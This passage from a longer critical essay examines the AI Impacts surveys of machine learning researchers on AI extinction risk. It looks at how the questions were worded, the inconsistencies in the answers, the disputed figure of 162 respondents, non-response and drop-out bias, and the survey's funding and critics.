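Offering larger payments to a smaller group works better as an experiment inside the main survey, and Christiano agreed that it could be a good way to measure non-response bias. If AI Impacts offered a few hundred randomly chosen people several hundred dollars each and half of them answered, it could compare their views with those of the people who answered for $50. Similar answers would be the first direct evidence that researchers who don't respond to the survey think like those who do. Grace's experience with $100 in 2022 suggests that larger payments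 might not raise the response rate, but that trial was informal and the 2023 trial suggested the opposite. In the October 2025 FAQ, AI Impacts lists non-response bias among the survey's most serious limitations and says it could still try "paying some respondents much more than $50".

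## What the extinction questions measure

Even if the sample were perfectly representative, it would still be unclear what respondents meant by 5%. AI Impacts has asked about the worst outcomes in four different ways since 2016, and the answers are less consistent than they appear from the medians.

In the oldest version, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The question gives fast-growing human flourishing as an example of the best kind and human extinction as an example of the worst. In 2016, the median respondent put 5% on "extremely bad".

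The obvious complaint is that the question is vague, because it gives extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome and sets no minimum severity. A respondent might also have in mind a permanent dictatorship or a war that kills a billion people. Nobody could tell from the 2016 answers how much of the 5% was for extinction.

### Naming extinction

In 2022, AI Impacts added two questions that mention extinction outright. One asks for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The other asks about the same outcome but limits the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

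Accounts differ on why the team asked for more detail. Piper (2024), in *expert survey on ai risk*, a report for Vox, writes that the team was "responding to criticism of the 2016 survey." Piper names no critics and lists only doubts about other things, such as whether the survey's authors had biased the results or whether respondents had thought hard about their answers.

AI Impacts has described the change without mentioning critics. On its results page for the 2022 wave, it says it wanted to clarify what participants mean by "extremely bad". Grace's announcement that August, reposted by Stein-Perlman (2022) in *2022 AI expert survey results*, mentions "a couple of new questions that seemed too interesting not to add", presumably these two. AI Impacts gives its fullest explanation in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), where it tells readers that they "might wonder" whether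 the category includes many scenarios less bad than extinction, and says that the team added the questions "to check". The vagueness complaint raises the same doubt, so the new questions do address it, but only Piper says that criticism prompted them.

The 2023 wave added a third version, the same as the first but with the words "within the next 100 years". AI Impacts lists it among the changes from earlier waves and doesn't link it to any criticism. These are the results for all four questions:

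| Question | Wave | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run impact, assuming HLMI | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| Extremely bad long-run impact, assuming HLMI | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 2022 | 149 | 5% | – | Under half (own calculation) |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
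| The same, through loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | – | At least half (own calculation) |
| The same, through loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues chart the means for the two direct questions in 2022 but don't print the numbers, and they don't give the shares of respondents who answered 10% or more. The two calculated entries come from the limits that the medians set on those shares.

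The last column depends on correcting one error in the journal paper. In the passage on extinction, Grace and colleagues write that between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance, but their abstract and the relevant chart give the threshold as at least 10%. The abstract must be right, because the median answer to the loss-of-control question was 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% had answered above 10%.

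### A median that hardly moves

Opinion changed more than the constant 5% median for "extremely bad" suggests. The mean rose from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022 before falling back, and most of the movement was among the most worried respondents. According to AI Impacts, the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% to 9% between the first two waves, which left the median unchanged.

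Grace and colleagues write that the mean probability of extreme outcomes, good and bad together, has "fallen slightly" since 2022. Nearly all of the fall was in the mean for extremely bad outcomes, which dropped by five points, or more than a third, while the mean for extremely good outcomes went from 24% to 23% (own calculation). The 2022 sample was small, but chance does not explain the five-point drop (own calculation).

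The mean probability respondents gave to an "on balance bad" outcome rose from 14% in 2016 to 17% in 2022 and 18% in 2023. Adding the "extremely bad" category brings the totals to 23%, 31% and 27% (own calculation), so respondents in 2023 were more pessimistic overall than those in 2016, though no more worried about catastrophe.

### The loss-of-control anomaly

The loss-of-control question describes a special case of the general one, because AI could also cause human extinction while under human control, for example if a terrorist group used it to design a virus. Extinction from loss of control therefore can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Yet in both 2022 and 2023, the median answer to the loss-of-control question was twice the median answer to the general one.

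AI Impacts pointed this out itself in 2022 and suggested two causes. The first was noise. A different random group of about 150 people had answered each question, so the medians could easily have come out in the wrong order.

The second was the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely an event is by how well it matches a mental picture. A detailed story can seem more likely than a bare outcome, even though every added detail makes it less likely. Readers of "extinction from AI advances" have to imagine how it could happen, whereas "human inability to control" AI systems gives them a story.

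Noise is a less satisfying explanation after the 2023 survey, which found the same anomaly with over four times as many people in each group. But the anomaly is smaller than the medians imply, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the median jumps from one popular answer to the next. On the general question, 47% of people answered 10% or more, so the median was 5%. On the loss-of-control question, 51% did, and that difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median to 10%.

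If the two questions had the same true answer, a gap of four points between groups of this size would occur by chance about one time in ten (own calculation). If respondents see other routes to extinction, the loss-of-control answers should be clearly lower, and the observed gap would be less likely to occur by chance. Grace and colleagues don't report a test of the difference.

Perhaps respondents think that nearly all extinction risk comes from loss of control. The two questions would then have almost the same true answer, and a little noise could reverse their order. But this fits poorly with another part of the 2023 survey, in which people rated how much concern various scenarios deserve. They rated AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, as deserving more concern than a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were not set right.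 Those ratings are for the next thirty years and include harms far short of extinction, so they don't rule out this explanation.

Misreading the question could also produce the anomaly. It asks for the probability of human inability to control AI "causing" extinction. A quick reader might take the inability as given and estimate only how likely it is to cause extinction. That probability can reasonably be higher than the overall risk. In 2022 AI Impacts put optional comment boxes after the extinction questions too, so the comments might show whether anyone read the question this way.

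Grace and colleagues call the answers to the three direct questions "mostly consistent, with medians of 5% or 10%". That is a fair description of their rough size, since the share of people giving at least 10% only varies from 41% to 51%, and no version produced a median of 0.1% or 40%. But it overstates their logical consistency. In the one comparison where the cause of extinction fixes the order by definition, the answers came out backwards twice. Grace and colleagues are also stricter about timing, treating a doubling between two framings as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

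The inconsistency weakens an argument in AI Impacts' FAQ. Grace reasons that if one random group puts at least a 5% chance on extinction within a century, and another puts at least 5% on a more specific version, then researchers as a whole must put at least 5% on extinction from AI at any time and by any route. This works if people answer the questions in a logically consistent way. But the specific version had a median of 10%, so by the same reasoning the general question should have a median of at least 10%. When AI Impacts asked the general question, the median was 5%.

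A risk within a century can't exceed the risk over all time, and answers to the 100-year version were lower, as they should be. The share giving at least 10% was six points lower, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (own calculation). The mean was also lower, at 14.4% rather than 16.2%, as if respondents placed almost nine-tenths of the danger within the next hundred years (own calculation). So respondents do react sensibly to the question's wording. Perhaps this is because a deadline obviously lowers the risk, while a specific cause seems to raise it.

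### "Extremely bad" and extinction

AI Impacts asked the direct questions to learn what people mean by "extremely bad". In March 2023, after seeing medians of 5% and 10%, it guessed that much of the "extremely bad" probability was "pointing at human extinction levels of disaster". Grace and colleagues similarly write that the closeness of the 2023 answers to each other "might suggest" that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined involved extinction or similar disempowerment.

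The medians are close, but in 2023 the mean was 9% for extremely bad outcomes and 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment. Extremely bad outcomes are the broader category, so their mean should be higher, and with samples this large the difference is far greater than chance would explain (own calculation). Grace and colleagues note that the share of people giving at least 10% is "somewhat lower" for the broader category, but they don't discuss why.

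This isn't quite a contradiction, because the older question covers only the impact of HLMI and so leaves out a catastrophe caused by a weaker AI system before HLMI exists. But that would explain the whole gap only if respondents expected more than two-fifths of the extinction risk to come from such systems (own calculation).

The format probably matters too. Respondents to the older question must divide 100% among five outcomes, and they can express considerable worry by assigning probability to "on balance bad". The direct question offers only one outcome, so worried respondents may give it a larger number because they have nowhere else to record their worry.

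Reading about the dangers of AI might lead people to give higher estimates of the risk of extinction. In the 2022 questionnaire, the extinction questions come after two pages on AI safety. One presents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a capable machine will pursue exactly the goal it has been given, with possibly disastrous results for anything the goal leaves out. The other defines AI safety research and mentions "long-term existential risks". AI Impacts confirms that the direct extinction question comes at the end of the survey. In 2023, 1,322 people answered about Russell's argument and 1,329 about the priority of safety research, apparently two separate random halves. AI Impacts could compare the extinction answers of the two halves to see whether Russell's argument raised them.

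Or people may not regard disempowerment as extremely bad. A respondent who expects machines to make all the important decisions while humans live in comfort could call this permanent and severe disempowerment but only "on balance bad". Such answers would be coherent, but they would mean that the direct questions measure something different from the worst category in the older question and so couldn't be used to interpret it.

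Grace and colleagues report only group results. But nearly all respondents in 2023 answered both kinds of question, so AI Impacts could check how many individuals gave extinction or disempowerment a higher probability than they gave an extremely bad outcome. Outsiders could too, because the anonymised answers are public.

### Extinction or disempowerment

The direct questions replaced one vague category with two outcomes. The meaning of extinction is clear, but "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" might mean a handful of survivors in a ruined world, or eight billion healthy people with no say over their future. People could reasonably disagree about whether a worldwide dictatorship that relied on AI would qualify, since the dictator would be human.

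AI Impacts chose the broad wording deliberately. Grace explains that the team was interested in scenarios that are effectively the end of humanity, not just those in which everyone dies. The broad category is right for some purposes. For example, a government deciding how much to spend on preventing such a catastrophe may not care much whether it would kill everyone.

But Grace also lists the ambiguity among the survey's main limitations. It isn't clear how much of their probability respondents put on literal extinction, and Grace sees some evidence that the fraction is low. Some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments, and AI researchers in general seem to express more concern about things other than extinction. If many respondents have something else in mind, Grace writes, simplifying the results to "risk of extinction" can be misleading. It could be more misleading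 than people expect, because the two outcomes may bring different causes to mind.

The 2023 survey provides a little more evidence on this. Grace and colleagues report that 47% of respondents thought a scenario in which near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless deserved substantial or extreme concern. A respondent who understood "disempowerment" this way could give a high probability on the direct question without expecting anyone to die.

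This is a real concession, but AI Impacts' own labels encourage the simplification. The journal paper's section on these questions is headed "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?", and the heading on the results page for the 2023 wave is just "Human extinction". The abstract has the more careful wording "outcomes as bad as human extinction", but according to Scientific American, the headlines in early January 2024 were all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

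Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Ezra Karger and colleagues on a forecasting tournament that asked about extinction alone. AI experts in the tournament gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. AI Impacts' respondents gave 5% for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. The two-point difference may not be due to the inclusion of disempowerment, because the confidence interval for the 3% runs from about 0.5% to 10%, and the tournament's experts were a small group chosen in a different way.

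AI Impacts could separate the outcomes by asking for two probabilities, one for extinction and one for disempowerment without extinction. It could give this version to a random subset of respondents, as it did with the 100-year version, and keep the old wording for the rest. Without such a change, the survey can only support claims about extinction or a comparable loss of control over the future, not about extinction alone.

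### Whether 5% means 5%

Most people rarely need to distinguish between a chance of one in twenty and one in twenty thousand. A survey respondent who gives "5%" as the probability of something remote and frightening may mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

Karger and colleagues found that how they asked about risk greatly affected the answers in a survey of the public that accompanied their tournament. The participants were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote about the project with its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute. Some of them first read examples of rare events unrelated to AI, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median estimate of existential risk was about 1 in 15 million, nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the 5% median among people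 who answered in the usual way.

If AI researchers were nearly as easily influenced, the 5% median would be a very poor measure of how large they think the risk is. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a forum post about the tournament, pointed out that the effect could be far weaker in experts and still matter. A drop of three orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20,000 (own calculation). The commenter wanted someone to repeat the experiment with experts. Another commenter suspected that the long list of rare events had lowered the answers more than the switch from percentages to odds had.

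Grace and colleagues accept in the journal paper that a similar effect "might apply to our participants", although the participants' expertise and quantitative training may make them less susceptible. In the FAQ, published the same month, Grace argues that the effect is unlikely to be a big issue.

One is about rounding. A person whose real guess is 0.0001%, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, and is unlikely to write 5%. Grace suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers do stand for tiny fractions, but replacing them with smaller numbers wouldn't change the median. This is correct, but it rules out only one way 5% could be wrong. The college graduates in the other study also gave a median of 5% when asked in the usual way, so if anything inflated their answers, it wasn't rounding.

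Grace also considers what the higher answers would mean if 5% really meant less than 1%. Many respondents gave answers such as 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if these were all confused attempts to express minuscule numbers. It would be just as odd if only the answers around 5% were confused, since the true distribution would then have many people above 10% and hardly any near 5%. This is a better argument because it shows that a sizeable group is seriously worried, though the median respondent could still hold a vaguer opinion than the number suggests.

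As of October 2025, Grace knew of only one observation of the experiment's effect and considered it extreme and surprising. Even if the effect proved to be widespread, someone would still have to show that the lower answers were more reliable. That is reasonable, because a list of lightning strikes and similar accidents could pull estimates down, just as a percentage scale pulls them up. But it leaves both the 5% and the 1 in 15 million in doubt. If neither format is known to reveal what people believe, common use is not a reason to trust percentages more.

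Finally, Grace expects that if the effect were real and lasting, people would lower their estimates sharply as they thought more about AI risk and came across other rare events to compare it with. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines instead gave higher estimates on the direct extinction questions, with a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little. But Grace and colleagues warn, about a similar comparison, that people may think a lot about a topic because it already worries them. Those who looked into AI risk and dismissed it may have stopped thinking about it.

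Some of the respondents' other answers make it harder to take the probabilities literally. In 2023, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" due to misunderstandings of AI research. Only 31% thought Russell's problem was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable (own calculation). *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a commentary on LessWrong, finds the stated levels of concern seemingly contradictory, since anyone who believed in a 10% chance of extinction from AI should be extremely concerned.

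Researchers who had carefully considered a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe and meant it literally would probably have answered some of these questions differently, though each answer has another possible explanation. Respondents may have been thinking of the public's misunderstandings rather than their colleagues' worries. They may consider Russell's problem important but too hard to work on yet, and 57% did rate it as harder than other problems. The concern ratings covered only the next thirty years, and none of the listed scenarios was extinction itself.

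AI Impacts already divides its extinction question among random groups, so it could test the effect on its own respondents with little extra work. One group could answer in the form "1 in X" without seeing examples, and another could give percentages after reading the examples. This would separate the two changes that the earlier experiment made together. A third group could read examples of more common misfortunes, with chances of one in ten or one in fifty, to test whether answers can be raised as easily as lowered.

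## How many people answered about extinction

In the spring of 2023, one result from the 2022 survey became famous as the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Sceptics soon replied that only 162 people had answered the question behind it, about 4% of those AI Impacts had contacted. The number 162 is correct, but the best-known rebuttal was wrong about why so few people answered.

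### From a median to "half of AI researchers"

AI Impacts first published the result in August 2022 as a single line on a web page. Under the question about human inability to control AI, it wrote "Median 10%" without giving the number of answers. A median of 10% means that at least half of the answers were 10% or higher, so "half gave at least a 10% chance" is a fair restatement, provided it refers to the people who answered.

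On 24 March 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two founders of the Center for Humane Technology, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, brought the result to a much larger audience in the New York Times. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), they asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half of its engineers give it a 10% chance of crashing. They described the survey's participants as "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" and attributed the 10% figure to half of them. But the survey's 738 respondents include everyone who answered any part of it, and AI Impacts had invited authors from two conferences regardless of who employed them.

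A month later the physicist Max Tegmark compared AI to an incoming asteroid. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an article for Time, made the claim twice and linked it to AI Impacts' results page. The wording changed as the claim spread:

| Version | Whose opinion | Outcome | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey question | 162 respondents | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Human inability to control AI |
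| Harari and colleagues | Half of "over 700" researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Future AI systems |
| Harris's website | Half of AI researchers | Extinction | Human inability to control AI |
| Tegmark | Half of AI researchers | Extinction | AI |

Harari and colleagues kept the reference to disempowerment, which the other two dropped. Only Harris's website kept the reference to loss of control. That omission matters because AI Impacts got a lower median, 5%, when it asked about extinction from AI in general.

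Stuff's *Hold your AI horses experts warn* (2023) repeated the New York Times version of the claim in April, and Futurism quoted Tegmark's sentence.

### The 4% rebuttal

Mathias Sundin, who writes for Warp News as "The Angry Optimist", published the rebuttal *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* on 9 May 2023. He divided the 162 answers to the extinction question by the 4,271 people AI Impacts had contacted and called the result, 4%, the question's response rate. Of the 738 people who took the survey, 22% answered the question, which Sundin also considered low. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, recommended the article the next day.

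Sundin may not have been the first to check the claim. The article credits James Smith with some of the calculations and refers readers to a separate fact-check by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who was also unconvinced by the survey.

Several of Sundin's complaints are right. This question did not get over 700 answers, and authors at two machine learning conferences are not a representative sample of all AI researchers. The people spreading the claim also picked the extinction question with the higher median and left out the hopeful answers. On the question about the long-run impact of HLMI, for example, 20% of respondents gave at least even odds to an extremely good outcome, and 9% to an extremely bad one.

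But Sundin left out a result that supports a milder version of the claim. Of the 559 people who answered that same question, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, with a margin of error of about four points (own calculation). Without relying on the 162 answers, Tegmark could have written that about half of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome such as extinction.

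Sundin's headline also goes too far in the other direction, because a claim based on few answers is uncertain but not necessarily false.

Giansiracusa, a mathematician, objected to the plane comparison because airlines gain nothing by telling passengers that flying is risky, whereas AI experts benefit from the impression that their technology is immensely powerful. That might be true of company executives, but it is less convincing for conference authors who answered anonymously. In 2023, the median answer was also the same for researchers in industry and academia.

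*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the claim with how calmly machine learning researchers discuss advanced AI in public. A commenter doubted that the survey data supported the claim. The researchers' calm could also be a reason to doubt it, although people don't always act on a risk they would acknowledge in a questionnaire.

### Why 576 people gave no answer

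Of the 738 people who took the 2022 survey, 576 did not answer the question about loss of control. Some never saw it because the software had assigned them other questions. Others might have skipped it or left the survey before reaching it. Sundin calculated percentages as if all 576 had declined to answer.

Very few of the missing people can have skipped the question. According to Grace and colleagues, over 90% of the people who saw each question answered it. They say this right after giving completion figures for both waves, so it presumably applies to 2022 as well. If so, at most 18 people skipped the question. Another 202 did not finish the survey. Even if all of them would otherwise have answered the question, that leaves at least 356 people, or 62% of the missing, whom the software never assigned to it (own calculation).

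Assignment probably explains even more than that, because most of the 202 would have been given other questions. If all 202 had finished the survey, about 220 people would have answered the question instead of 162 (own calculation).

A response rate isn't useful if it counts people who weren't assigned the question together with people who declined to answer. If all 4,271 researchers had taken the survey and the same share of participants had answered this question, it would have received about 940 answers, and Sundin's first method would have given a "response rate" of 22% (own calculation).

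AI Impacts had disclosed the random assignment. It wrote on its original results page that participants received randomised subsets of the questions and that only "a subset" received a question about extinction. In the August 2022 announcement, Grace mentioned that different people had received the two extinction questions. But without the number of answers, readers couldn't tell how small the subset was, and anyone who found the 162 answers in the downloadable data could easily have thought, wrongly, that many participants had refused to answer.

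### The margin of error for 162 answers

Random assignment doesn't favour worried or unworried people, but it does make the result less precise. For 81 people out of 162, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{162}} \approx 0.077$$

or nearly eight percentage points either way. The share giving at least a 10% chance could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 58%. If all 738 people had answered, the margin would have been under four points (own calculation). So "half" could have been "two-fifths" with a different draw of respondents, but chance alone would be very unlikely to turn a tenth of respondents into half.

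Sundin reports that 81 people gave 10% or more, but this is probably just half of the 162 answers. With an even number of answers, the median is the average of the middle two. If exactly 81 people had answered 10% or more, one of the middle two answers would have been below 10%, and the median would be 10% only by coincidence, such as if the two were 5% and 15%. More likely, both were 10%, in which case at least 82 people gave 10% or more (own calculation).

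### Skipped questions

In the 2023 survey, an average of 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. The most skipped question, which 90% answered, asked how many years it would take to automate the job of AI researcher. That question is not directly about extinction, so there is no sign that people were avoiding the alarming questions in particular.

Everyone who saw the question on long-run impact answered it, probably because the software required an answer to continue. Few people can have quit out of annoyance at this requirement, since only 74 of the 2,778 respondents have no recorded answer to the question (own calculation).

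### People who left before the end

Grace's FAQ, which AI Impacts published on 31 October 2025, has separate entries on skipped questions, on whether only "a handful" of people answered about extinction, and on drop-out. Each entry begins with "No". The figures are for 2023, but Grace writes that the other surveys are "very similar". For drop-out, that isn't true:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
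| Answered at least one question | 738 | 2,778 |
| Answered about long-run impact | 559 (76%) | 2,704 (97%) |
| Answered a direct extinction question | 311 (42%) | 2,637 (95%) |
| Finished the survey | 536 (73%) | 2,650 (95%) |

(Percentages for 2022, apart from the share who finished, are own calculations.)

Grace tests the 2023 results by assuming the worst, that everyone who is missing was less worried than everyone who answered. If a share *f* of the people assigned to a question answered it, the true median is then at this point in the ranking of the published answers:

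$$\frac{f - 0.5}{f}$$

When 95% answer, the true median is at about the 47th percentile of the answers if everyone who didn't answer would have given a lower number. AI Impacts uses the 47.5th percentile for the question on long-run impact and the 45th for the extinction questions, and reports that the answer is 5% at both points. The 45th is lower than necessary because Grace subtracts 5% for people who left and another 5% for people who skipped the extinction question, although the 95% who answered it already excludes both groups.

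Grace's conclusion is right for 2023, at least for the 5% median. It doesn't extend to the 10% median for loss of control, because Grace pools all three versions of the extinction question. On the loss-of-control version, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. In the worst case, that share falls to 48%, which puts the median below 10% (own calculation).

The same test gives a much less reassuring result for 2022, the wave at issue in the argument over the 162 answers. It works best for the question on long-run impact, because Grace and colleagues say that all participants received it. The response counts support this, since more people answered the question than finished the survey, which would hardly be possible if only some of them had received it. So nearly all of the 179 missing people must have left early or skipped the question. If they were all less worried than everyone who answered,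 the median for all participants would be at the 34th percentile of the published answers (own calculation).

AI Impacts doesn't give the answer at that point in the ranking. A quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%, so the worst-case median is above zero but no higher than 5%.

The shares giving at least a 10% chance change as follows in the worst case (own calculation):

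| Question | Published share | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact, 2022 | 48% | 36% |
| Loss of control, 2022 | About 50% | 36% |
| Long-run impact, 2023 | 38% | 37% |
| Loss of control, 2023 | 51% | 48% |

The calculation for the 2022 question about loss of control assumes that 27% of the people who would have received it had already left the survey, the same share as in the survey overall, and that nobody skipped the question.

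The worst case is very unlikely, because people also leave surveys when they are busy or bored. If the people who left early in 2022 were half as likely as the others to give loss of control a probability of at least 10%, the true share would be about 43% (own calculation), which is still a large minority.

Another reason not to worry, according to the FAQ, is that people who objected to questions about extinction would have left on reaching them, and hardly anyone did in 2023. But a fair number might have in 2022. Assuming everyone who finished the 2022 survey answered the question about long-run impact, 23 of the people who left did so after answering it, and the other 179 left before or at it (own calculation). In the 2023 survey, that question was on the third page and was the first to mention extinction. If the order was the same in 2022, most of the people who left did so within the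 first few pages. They may have tired of forecasting dates before they reached the question, or they may have left because it mentioned extinction.

The 2023 results provide a rough check on whether drop-out inflated the 2022 figures. If it did, the figures should have fallen in 2023, when nearly everyone stayed to the end. The figure for long-run impact fell from 48% to 38%, which is close to the worst case for 2022, but the figure for loss of control stayed at about half. The long-run impact comparison is more precise because it has more answers, but the fall could have other causes, so it can't establish that drop-out raised the 2022 figures.

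The 2022 data could provide a better test, because many of the people who left early had presumably already forecast a date for HLMI or for the automation of occupations. If their forecasts resembled those of people who stayed, they would be less likely to have left because of their opinions about AI. Grace and colleagues do not report this comparison.

### Changes in the reporting

AI Impacts updated its 2022 results page on 26 May 2023, about two weeks after Sundin's article, adding charts and a note that at least half of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance or more. The updated page also lists the New York Times essay among the survey's notable citations. It still doesn't give the number of people who answered each question or correct the essay's "over 700".

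The 2023 survey had many more answers, including 661 on the loss-of-control version. That halved the margin of error for that version to just under four points (own calculation). AI Impacts hasn't said that the argument over the 162 answers led to the increase.

In the 2025 journal paper, Grace and colleagues give the number of answers to each extinction question in both waves. An appendix charts how participants moved through each survey and how many answers were analysed at each stage. The paper also lists the answers that the team excluded, including only two extinction answers from the 2023 survey, both of them impossible probabilities. Putting these details on the original results page would have prevented much of the confusion in 2023.

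The abstract also now gives a range instead of relying on a single version of the question. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A writer can still quote only the highest figure, but readers of the abstract can see the full range. An abstract on the 2023 results had already given such a range in January 2024.

Only the FAQ explicitly responds to misunderstandings. In it, Grace accepts that "insufficient description of the methodology" may have been partly to blame, and calls the 2022 blog post "terse". But the FAQ attributes the confusion about extinction to the survey's three versions of the question, which meant that only about a quarter of respondents answered the one about the next hundred years. That version didn't exist in 2022, when many respondents received no direct question about extinction.

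Grace and colleagues make a similar mistake in the journal paper. They write that, in both 2022 and 2023, most participants gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment, and that this held across four questions, "two assigned to each participant". This is true of 2023, but in 2022 there were only three such questions, and at least about 190 people must have finished the survey without seeing either of the direct ones (own calculation).

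### Who counts as a respondent

AI Impacts uses "respondents" in two ways. When it reports response and completion rates, it means everyone who answered at least one question. When it reports opinions, it usually means the people who answered a particular question. On the 2022 results page, "738 responses" has the broader meaning and "48% of respondents" the narrower one. About 268 people gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance (own calculation), not the roughly 354 that a reader would get by taking 48% of 738.

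People still make this mistake. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the 48% to a survey of 738 conference "attendees". The percentage is right, but 559 people answered the question, and AI Impacts had invited authors, whether or not they attended.

The narrower meaning is standard in survey reports and causes little trouble when the number of answers appears beside the percentage. Grace and colleagues give that number in many captions and in parts of the text, but not in the abstract, where the 38% comes from 2,704 people and the 51% from 661. In the discussion, they also generalize beyond their respondents, writing that their results suggest concern about existential risk is "widely held within the AI research community". This is more cautious than Tegmark's "half of AI researchers", but it still assumes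 that the people who answered are like those who did not.

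## Funding, affiliation and publication

Other critics distrust the survey because of who runs and funds it. In early 2024, soon after the 2023 results came out, Scientific American reported that some AI researchers thought the results were biased towards alarm. The magazine linked this concern to AI Impacts' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources where they will do the most good and increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A group with such backers might have an interest in finding that researchers also fear AI.

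### What the four critics said

Scientific American attributes the suggestion that money had influenced the survey only to "some researchers". Four named critics spoke to the magazine, but it does not report any of them saying this, and their objections were more specific.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to participate after reading the questions. Dietterich liked some of them but thought that many were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions require respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich argued that almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion.

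The complaint is partly right about the question on long-run impact, which respondents had to answer on the assumption that HLMI will exist. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of being extremely bad if it does, has to answer 5%, even though they put the overall risk at 2.5%. But the median answer could still have been 0%, which would have been hard to present as alarming. The direct extinction questions also didn't include the assumption, and their medians were 5% or 10%, so the assumption can't have produced the headline figure.

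Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. Van Erven objected that it invites speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, what the AI could do, or when. The objection about mechanism is mostly correct, since only one version of the extinction question gives a cause, and it is just human inability to control AI. Van Erven also thought such vague ideas were dangerous because they draw attention away from more urgent problems.

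Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied effective altruists' campaigns about AI, said people were growing less willing to let the movement set the agenda for the AI industry and its regulation. Her objection is more to the movement's influence than to the questionnaire.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the choice of venues, which AI Impacts had expanded from two to six without including the main AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. Adding them might not have changed the medians much, since they are presumably much smaller than the other six, but it would have included more people who study the harms AI already causes. Mitchell had ignored the invitation and suspected that other busy people had too, leaving a more junior sample. Highly cited researchers did respond less often, but their answers were similar to those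 of other researchers.

### The funders

AI Impacts' best-documented funder is Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that promotes effective altruism. Its list of grants to AI Impacts has six entries totalling about $1.5 million (own calculation), ranging from $32,000 in 2016 to $620,000 in 2023. One grant of $345,000 was for the survey itself. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a grant record from the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, dates the award to August 2023, two months before the survey. Open Philanthropy files the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", so it regards the survey as part of its work on AI risk.

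Grace and colleagues name only Open Philanthropy as a funder in the 2024 preprint, but add the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, in the 2025 journal version. They don't explain the addition, but the journal version also covers the 2022 wave, which may have had different funding. AI Impacts had expected money for that wave from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. The fund encouraged the project but didn't pay for it, because FTX went bankrupt.

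The personal connections are also close. Both versions of the paper thank a long list of people for help, including Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn, a major donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. Neither version describes what each person did. Before the first survey, Grace had also written a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. (These affiliations don't seem to have affected response rates in the informal trial of logos in 2022.)

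### Grace's replies

Grace told Scientific American that criticism of the team for being effective altruists was "probably hard to head off". Asked about bias on the subject, Grace mentioned having written "one of the best pieces on the counterarguments" to the claim that AI will drive humanity extinct. Grace also said that people at AI Impacts hold more varied beliefs than outsiders think, and that there should be at least one survey of whether AI researchers worry about existential risk.

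The piece on counterarguments shows that Grace understands the sceptics and is willing to make their case in public, which would be unusual for someone raising alarm on request. It doesn't show that the survey questions are neutral. Grace and Nathan Young also wrote a 2024 post on the AI Impacts blog called "Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk". Outsiders can't check the claim about colleagues' beliefs.

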